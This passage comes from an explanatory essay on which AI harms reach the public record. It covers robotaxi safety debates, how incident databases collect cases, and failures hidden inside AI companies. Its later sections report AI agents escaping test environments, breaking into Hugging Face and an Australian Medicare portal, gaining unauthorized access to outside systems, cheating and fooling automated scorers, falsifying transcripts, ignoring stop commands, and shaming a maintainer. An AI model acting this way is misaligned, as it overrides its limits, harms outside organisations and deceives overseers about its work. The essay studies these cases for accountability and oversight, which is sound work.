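Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, criticizes such reactions in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026). He argues that people compare driverless cars with an idealized version of themselves, since nearly every driver claims to be above average, and that this double standard causes deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, takes a similar view. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he says the standard should be "progress, not perfection," and warns against overreacting to a single viral video.

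Injury rates allow a rough estimate of the harm from suspending a driverless fleet. Human drivers have 1.21 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo by the IIHS figures, and 3.10 more by Waymo's own. If regulators had taken the whole fleet off the road for a month, and people had driven the same 12 million miles instead, there would have been about 15 to 37 more injury crashes. No one would have attributed those crashes to the regulators' excessive caution.

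The estimate is probably somewhat high, because human drivers wouldn't replace every robotaxi mile, some of which are driven empty between passengers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The estimate also can't be applied to the freeway ban. IIHS left freeways out of its comparison, and Waymo only began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, so most of its safety record comes from other roads. Waymo may be safer than people on freeways too, but the published rates don't establish that. The DMV didn't restrict the service on ordinary streets, where the evidence is strongest.

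Slotkin's main example is less convincing than the crash data. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymos treated the dead signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Cars blocked intersections, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin points out that no Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt, while about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and those deaths don't make the news.

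The contrast is unfair to human drivers because they cover far more miles. At the human rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's fleet would have had a fatal crash only about once every four months, so you'd expect a day without a death from either kind of driver. Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that night, which is better evidence that most of them coped. But the cars that stopped show a risk that human drivers don't pose in the same way, because the cars were waiting for answers from the same office, while people handle a dark signal on their own, with varying skill.

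Crash rates also don't measure how a stalled car affects other people. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Streetsblog USA objects more broadly that human drivers kill so many people that being safer than them is too low a standard. It would rather see cities invest in public transit, which is much safer than either driverless or human-driven cars. That is a fair point about transport policy, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what to do about a taxi ride that will happen in one kind of car or the other.

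Part of this disagreement comes from confusing the decision to allow driverless cars on the road with the decision about what to do when they have a known fault. Slotkin and Adkins are mainly arguing about the first, where it makes sense to compare the cars with human drivers. Once regulators know about a specific fault, the cars' average safety matters less. Carmakers have to recall a model with defective brakes even if it is safer overall than the cars around it, and people don't generally call that a double standard. The case for delay is weak if the fleet is already safer than human drivers and has no known dangerous fault, but it is much stronger for the particular conditions in which the cars keep failing.

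### How much explanation does a machine owe?

Philosophers have argued over a related double standard about explanations. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. Much human decision-making is opaque, even to the person doing it. When someone justifies a decision, we normally accept an account of what they believed and wanted, without asking for a description of their neurons.

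Zerilli and colleagues say that algorithms should meet the same standard as people. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance," which means explaining behavior by treating something as if it had beliefs and goals. Such an explanation would describe what the system was trying to do and what information it acted on. They prefer this to explanations of a system's internal architecture, and worry that some proposed rules would set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

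Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations call for more transparency from an algorithm than from a person, and that this double standard matters especially for automated transport.

The Tempe crash illustrates why it might. In terms of beliefs and goals, the car hit Herzberg because it didn't believe she was a pedestrian about to cross its path. We might accept that explanation from a human driver, who could have misjudged a shape in the dark, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide what to change. Someone had to look inside the system to discover that it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, a fault that would have put people at risk wherever Uber's cars drove.

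How much explanation is enough depends on who needs it and what they will do with it. A rejected loan applicant may mostly want to know which facts counted against them, and the standard Zerilli and colleagues propose could serve them well. A regulator deciding whether thousands of cars can go back on the freeway needs to know how the software produced the error and whether the update changed that. In Austin, the remote worker's "no" was a good reason for the car to drive on, and a person who gave that reason might be excused. But it doesn't explain why the car had to ask about a bus with flashing lights, or how many other cars would have asked the same question.

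## Which AI harms never reach the public record?

Harms are most likely to go unrecorded when they are small, slow, private or hard to trace to a machine, or when they happen where few journalists are looking. Driverless cars are unusual because a regulator makes companies report their crashes. For most other uses of AI, a harm enters the public record only if someone thinks it worth publishing and another person or a program then picks it out of the news.

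### How the databases find their cases

Volunteers had sent the AI Incident Database 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and 123 named contributors accounted for 84 percent of them. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and pass it on, though some use keyword alerts or translation software. Human editors then decide whether each submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in the database, with between one and 58 reports each. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on public submissions, mainly of news articles, which its editors review.

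The OECD's monitor uses software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes only events tagged with an AI-related concept, about 1,000 a day, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found, about 10 a day and about 30 a day, and says these are probably only a subset of those that occur worldwide.

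Volunteers and software can both miss a harm that has been written about. If a newspaper describes an unfair benefits decision without mentioning that software made it, the event won't be tagged as AI-related, so it will never reach the language models. People also overlook articles: Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, says the AI Incident Database's editors had recently found a number of incidents they had missed.

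The databases can also count one harm more than once. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after a death could look like a second incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled the three databases into 1,901 incidents. To avoid double counting, it checked records up to 45 days apart for duplicates and treated later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident.

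### What a rising count can mean

Reports of AI incidents rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 brought more reports than all of 2024, according to AI Incident Database figures cited in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

People were also using AI much more. Business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. Incident reports seem to have grown far more slowly. Each use may have become safer, or journalists may have lost interest in failures that had become ordinary, and you can't tell which from the number of reports.

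Dividing incidents by the amount of AI news doesn't solve the problem. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That news also includes product launches and stock prices, so the share could fall just because companies announced more products.

A falling count can also mislead. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found that the AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attributed to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents.

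### Six filters between a harm and a database

The simple model earlier had three steps, but Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass to enter a public database. They contrast a US chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral with a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. The table covers both cases and fills in some details that Mengesha and colleagues leave open.

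| Filter | Viral chatbot reply | Postcode credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can detect the harm | The user sees the reply | Each applicant sees one refusal, not the pattern |
| Someone recognizes it as an AI failure | The chatbot plainly wrote it | The cause could be income, bank policy or a clerk |
| A record exists and survives | The user takes a screenshot | Only the lender has the scores, and may delete them |
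| The record reaches someone who reports it | The post spreads and the company issues a statement | No applicant can afford to pursue it and no journalist covers it |
| A database picks up the report | Many English-language outlets run the story | There is no article to find |
| The report fits the database's definition | Probably, if the reply harmed someone | Possibly not, if nobody can identify a specific event |

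In the example, the lender eventually replaces the credit model without anyone having identified the pattern, and no database has an entry for the harm to the people who were refused loans.

Moderate differences at each filter multiply into a very large one. Suppose the chatbot's reply has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter and the credit model's harm has a 20 percent chance. The reply has a 53 percent chance of entering the database, while the credit harm has a chance of about 1 in 15,600. If a new rule made lenders keep every score, the credit harm would always pass the recording filter, and its chance of entering the database would rise fivefold, but only to about 1 in 3,100.

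Other harms fall between these extremes. Mengesha and colleagues cite biased algorithms exposed through lawsuits, problems that academic surveys find before the media do, and terrorism-related incidents suppressed for national security reasons.

A harm can also be attributed to AI but not to a particular developer. More than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. When a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters name Meta but usually not the tool the scammer used, so the incident enters the database without being linked to the tool's developer.

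The database's own rules are the last filter. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event, a harm that probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI, and consequences beyond "ordinary friction." A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually counts as an "issue" rather than an incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report that two years after the database's launch, its review queue had a backlog of such issues.

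The guide also excludes some near misses. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, editors can record it. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually shouldn't, because the safeguard worked. That is reasonable for a database of harms, but it excludes some of the best early warnings, since a safeguard that has to stop the same robot every day will probably fail eventually.

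### Small harms and slow ones

A harm can be large in total but too small for any one person to report. If a government chatbot wastes ten minutes for each of a million people, they lose 19 years altogether, but each person experiences only an ordinary delay.

Amazon's handling of Alexa recordings is an example of a harm spread thinly over many people. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. A parent would have had trouble discovering that a recording still existed, and one leftover recording would hardly have made the news. The case became public because a regulator could examine what the company did with everyone's recordings. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the case in its analysis of 1,331 publicly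 reported AI incidents involving children.

Even serious harms can look small when a database counts events rather than victims. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour around the start of 2026. At that rate, Grok would produce about 160,000 images in a day, over a hundred times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Yet a database could reasonably record the whole episode as one incident.

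Slow harms are difficult to record because they may never produce a specific event. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their incidents from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. About a third of the incidents involved sexualization or sexual exploitation, and only 79 involved addiction or compulsive use. They warn against concluding that dependency matters less, because it builds up in private and rarely gives journalists anything definite to report.

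It has many opportunities to develop. A spring 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues found that 52 percent of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12 percent used them specifically for emotional support. Many of these teenagers may be fine, or even better off, but the 79 incidents don't help us estimate how many are worse off.

Dependency on AI sometimes becomes visible only when it ends in disaster. In one case, a 14-year-old formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues classified the harm as loss of life and recorded the dependency only as a cause, under the code "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design." They gave that code to 146 incidents, though coders agreed only moderately on causes. A teenager with a similar attachment who withdraws from friends but survives probably won't appear in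 the data.

The method of classification can also hide slow harms. Jiao and colleagues allowed each incident only one type of harm to an individual child. Their list included "desensitization" and "stigmatization," but no incident was coded as either. Perhaps nobody reported such harms, or perhaps they occurred in incidents that were coded for a more dramatic harm, so the lack of entries is not evidence that children are safe from them.

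### Errors nobody can check and alarms that don't sound

A lender can find out that its software wrongly approved a loan if the borrower defaults, but it never learns whether an applicant the software refused would have repaid. This means the lender can't tell mistaken refusals from correct ones. It could have years of data showing few bad loans and still be turning away thousands of reliable borrowers.

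Errors that nobody can check are nearly impossible to document, because documenting an error requires checking it. In 2025, a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. That error was easy to check, and anyone could see afterwards that the software was wrong. But if a program had labeled the same student likely to become violent, a search of the student's belongings could not have disproved the label.

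Errors of omission leave less evidence than false alarms. If the detector had missed a real gun that the student never took out, nobody would have known. Richards and colleagues list two omissions that did reach the AI Incident Database: one AI system missed poachers who harmed rhinos, and another failed to monitor declining water quality correctly. In both cases, someone could discover the damage without relying on the software.

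Even then, the software's responsibility can be hard to establish. The database's guide accepts omissions, but editors must still judge whether the harm would probably have occurred anyway. The monitoring system made the animals less safe if it replaced rangers who would have caught the poachers, but it merely failed to help if there had never been any rangers. An article about a dead rhino may not include enough information to tell which was the case.

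### The wrong category or the wrong country

A very reliable record can still miss harms that fall outside its definition. Mengesha and colleagues use federal crash reports to count driverless-car incidents involving injury or property damage. They found 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and have high confidence in these numbers because companies must file the reports. But the reports cover crashes, so they provide little information about robotaxi rides that go wrong without a collision.

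The Austin school district documented Waymos illegally passing its school buses, probably because the buses had cameras. A cyclist who brakes hard to avoid a robotaxi doesn't usually have such evidence. Similarly, the Waymos that stalled in the San Francisco blackout made news because there were so many at once. A single car blocking an intersection on an ordinary night might have annoyed a few drivers and been forgotten.

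Harms outside English-speaking countries can still become well known if an international outlet covers them. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to create fake nude images of female classmates. Reuters covered the case, and it is now a standard example in research on AI and children. Without that coverage, foreign researchers might never have heard of the case.

This gap can persist even in a large country with many journalists, such as India. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) says that India has no comprehensive AI law and that existing AI incident databases are voluntary and rarely specialize in one industry. It concludes that AI incidents in critical infrastructure go underreported. If faulty AI cut off mobile service in an Indian town, local papers might well report the outage without knowing that AI had caused it. The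 paper doesn't measure how many incidents go unreported, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

The victim's resources also affect what happens after a harm becomes public. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organizations receive more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a response on record, so they had few to compare. If complaining rarely achieves anything, individuals have less reason to make their next complaint public.

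### Subjects that drop out of the news

Some harms reach the record for a few years and then fade from it. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some gained share of coverage over time, some lost it, and some came and went. Attention shifted among subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

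A theme's share of coverage can fall even when the number of stories about it doesn't. If the media publish 100 stories about biased algorithms in each of two years, while the total number of stories about AI harms rises from 500 to 1,000, bias falls from 20 percent of coverage to 10 percent. The finding is therefore evidence of how media attention shifted, but it doesn't show which problems got better.

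But the number of reports on some subjects also fell. Booth says that reports in the AI Incident Database of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake videos have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

Discrimination may have become less common because companies fixed their systems. It seems at least as likely that deepfakes make better stories, since a reporter can show one to readers, while proving discrimination usually requires access to many decisions. The experiments described earlier also found that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible. Atherton told Booth that existing harms shouldn't be allowed to become "part of the background noise."

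### Two harms or 110,025

Counting the same harm in different ways can give very different results. Mengesha and colleagues based the earlier estimates of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm on usage figures. The table compares those estimates with what they found in two incident databases.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
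| AI Incident Database, harms in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |

The enormous figure comes from a language model that read each entry in the AI Incident Database and estimated the lowest and highest number of harms it described, and a program that added up the estimates. The 12 entries for 2025 included six individual cases, three safety tests that had produced harmful replies, and three broader stories. Almost all of the total comes from two of the broader stories, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

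OpenAI's statement described people at risk rather than bad replies, so the model appears to have counted exposure as harm. Without those two entries, the 2025 total would presumably be a few dozen at most. Anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that the harm had grown at least five-thousandfold in a year.

The researchers compared the model with human raters, and it agreed with them about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But the agreement scores covered which entries matched the question, not how many harms each entry contained. Their procedure also rules out reporting a trend if either year has fewer than three matching entries. 2024 had only two, so by that rule the AI Incident Database shouldn't have been used to show a trend here.

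Removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's entries reduced a nearly tenfold rise to an increase from one case to three, which is too few to conclude much.

The estimate from usage figures is far better, but a trend can reverse within a year without showing up in annual totals. Mengesha and colleagues assume that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have a relevant conversation. They estimate that in January 2024 chatbots had 34 million weekly US users and responded badly in 60 percent of relevant conversations, or about 31,000 harmful conversations a week. For December 2025, they estimate about 243 million weekly users and bad responses in only 8 percent of relevant conversations, or about 29,000 a week.

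The weekly number must have been much higher in between, because 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 is an average of 77,000 a week. So the annual total rose by two-thirds even though, on the same assumptions, the weekly number ended 2025 slightly below its level two years earlier. News coverage could easily have kept growing after the problem began to shrink, since lawsuits often come long after the conversations.

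All of this depends on rough assumptions. The researchers' model gives a 59 percent chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell, a 10 percent chance that harm per conversation rose, and a 32 percent chance that the evidence is inconclusive.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that when a harm is this private or widespread, researchers need surveys and data from the companies as well as incident counts. As of May 2026, Google hadn't published what share of people using Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot, seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

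## Which failures stay hidden inside AI companies?

Outsiders are least likely to learn about failures that happen while a company is training, testing or using its own AI agents. Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as running programs or browsing the web, instead of only answering questions. In 2026, the public learned of several cases of serious misconduct by agents, sometimes months after it happened. In some cases, the developer itself took weeks to notice.

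When an agent misbehaves in a company's own test, the company controls every step from noticing the error to reporting it. A robotaxi crash, by contrast, usually has witnesses, who can report it even if the company doesn't.

### Why outsiders see so little

Failures that stay hidden often have no victim outside the company. If an agent cheats on a test of its programming skills, it deceives only the people running the test, so nobody has a reason to report it to a newspaper or a regulator.

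A failure may also stay hidden because the result looks fine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose strategy for cheating an evaluation was to skip the tests of its code. Researchers could see this in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Someone who saw only a passing grade would have had no reason to look further.

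When an AI agent fails, the developer usually holds the records that would explain why. Public incident databases rarely include an agent's chain of thought or browser history, because companies contribute voluntarily and the material can be sensitive. Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger. It may have followed malicious instructions hidden on a web page, misunderstood the request, or learned a bad habit in training. Each cause needs a different fix, but outsiders can't tell which one was responsible. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators.

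AI companies run far more agents than people can check, so a company may have records that no one has read. Outsiders can't tell the failures a company keeps secret from the ones it hasn't discovered.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

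On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its own systems. It contacted Hugging Face on July 20, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21. OpenAI had needed a week after the break-in ended to discover that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On May 26, an internal team saw agents using an unsanctioned message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but decided they didn't need to stop it. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on July 7. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI concedes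 that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed related misconduct 55 days before the company connected its agents to the attack. A log entry or alert doesn't help much if the person who sees it thinks the behavior is harmless, or doesn't pass it on to someone who would recognize the problem.

The first public explanation was also incomplete. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the solutions to their test. On August 26, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents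 had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), only one or two were at first believed to be involved.

If agents cheat only to get the answers, a company can guard the answers more closely, but if they also try to pass off cheating as honest work, the company has to doubt even results that look legitimate. The investigators found that agents had falsified about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, though only in small ways and to fool the scorer rather than people.

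The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. Their work focused on July 7 to 13 and excluded the incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the events. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's own account to judge whether the company should have acted in May or June. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access that the NTSB gets. But Wijk and colleagues said the exercise set an excellent precedent.

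OpenAI could redact non-public information from the independent firms' report, but the firms say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from them.

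### Ninety-seven days in Australia

Before dawn on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded it internally by August 12. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff didn't see the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government told the public on September 24, and the prime minister criticized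 OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded it, at least 29 more before OpenAI told the agency, and another 14 before the government told the public. If OpenAI had sent its email on August 12, the agency would still have learned of the breach nearly eight weeks after it happened.

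The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. Because there was no visible harm, nobody was likely to complain. An employee who received a sensible summary of medical spending might not have asked how the agent got its figures.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). OpenAI published some of these cases earlier, but one from June 30 that first appeared on October 16 would have taken 108 days to become public. The count depends on how thoroughly the company searched and what it chose to publish, so a developer with a shorter list may have better agents or may have searched less thoroughly.

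### What a second search found

Anthropic's experience shows how much finding failures depends on the search for them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

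Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while assembling material for outside scrutiny by METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained the fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but the initial scan looked for signs of internet access, so the result is less informative about misconduct that stayed inside the company. The review also relied on one Claude model to recognize misconduct by others.

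An outside tester can notice failures sooner because it has its own records. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was published 80 days later. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally protect public models were off, so the rate of about one in five is not an estimate for ordinary use.

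The table compares the delays in the cases for which the dates are known at least roughly.

| Case and start date | Who noticed first | Days until the developer noticed | Days until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board, May 12 | OpenAI | 14 | 85 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 | Hugging Face | 9 | 5 for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Breach of the Medicare portal, June 19 | OpenAI | Up to 54 | 97 |
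| Fourth Claude incident, January | Anthropic | At least 182 | At least 221 |

The public learned about the message board on August 5, when OpenAI staff described it at a security conference. The break-in at Hugging Face became public soonest; Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it without waiting for the developer. But these delays come only from failures that someone found and disclosed, so we can't use them to estimate how many others remain undiscovered or how long ago those occurred.

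### Would the company know if the risk were higher?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It based this partly on the claim that the models probably couldn't commit serious misconduct without being caught. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, summarizes the reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence."

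How good that reasoning is depends on how likely the company would be to find the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that the company's checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks would catch the tendency nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they would catch it only three times in ten, the same clean result lowers it only to about 7 percent.

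In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

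Their agreement is less reassuring because it rests on the models' limited capabilities, and developers are working to make models more capable. A limit on capability lasts only until a model exceeds it, while a good safeguard might still work on next year's model. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its report, which lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

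METR's review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* also notes that Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test when it published the risk report. Anthropic therefore assessed known misconduct before studying one of the most relevant examples.

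METR's reviewers found gaps in internal monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outside reviewers can also see evidence that they aren't allowed to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't check most of what persuaded it.

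These problems extend beyond two companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented dozens more incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to give some outside assessors deeper access.

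### Searching for misconduct in public posts

Researchers can look for agent misconduct without a company's permission if users post about it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behavior, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI along with either scheming or a reaction such as shock. Each post had to include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model filtered these down to 183,420 posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images and scored each post out of 9 for evidence of scheming. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents, after they merged duplicates and removed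 experiments.

In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. In another, xAI's Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. In the highest-scoring incident, with 8 out of 9, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which hadn't explicitly called for such behavior.

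Most of the evidence is weaker than that. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 percent) scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score. A 5 means that scheming is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor, or there are doubts about credibility. Users can fake screenshots or leave out what they told the AI beforehand. Some cases rely on the AI's confession. One coding agent said it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry," but a system that invents results to placate a user might also invent a motive when the user demands one.

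The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Claude's scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 52 posts are far too few to measure rare mistakes, which matter here because only about one in 205 of the posts that reached Claude passed. If Claude had wrongly passed one in 400, about half of the 895 posts that passed would be false alarms.

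The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. A constant rate of false alarms would have produced an increase of about 1.7-fold, so it can't explain the trend. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the trend could reflect changes in the number of people using agents, their willingness to post good evidence, or the agents' behavior.

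The study is most useful for proving that certain behavior happens outside the laboratory and for finding cases that news-based incident databases miss. It is much less useful for estimating how much scheming goes on, because a post exists only if a user caught the AI and decided to tell people, so successful deception is missed. The researchers also excluded tests and experiments, during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude got into outsiders' systems.

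## When does it pay a company to hide a failure?

Hiding a failure pays when outsiders are unlikely to discover it and the extra penalty for concealment is too small to offset that low chance of discovery. Companies have more reason to hide failures when the penalty for the failure itself rises, and less when discovery becomes more likely. Evidence from aviation, medicine and mining mostly fits this account, though people under scrutiny sometimes respond in other ways, such as avoiding work in which failures are likely.

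### Comparing the two costs

Suppose a company finds a failure in its product that nobody outside knows about. If it reports the failure, it pays C, which includes fines and lawsuits as well as the customers it loses. If it hides the failure, it pays nothing unless someone discovers it, which happens with probability p. It then pays C plus an extra penalty f for the concealment. Hiding therefore costs p(C + f) on average, and reporting is cheaper when:

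**C < p(C + f)**

which is the same as:

**f > C(1 − p) / p**

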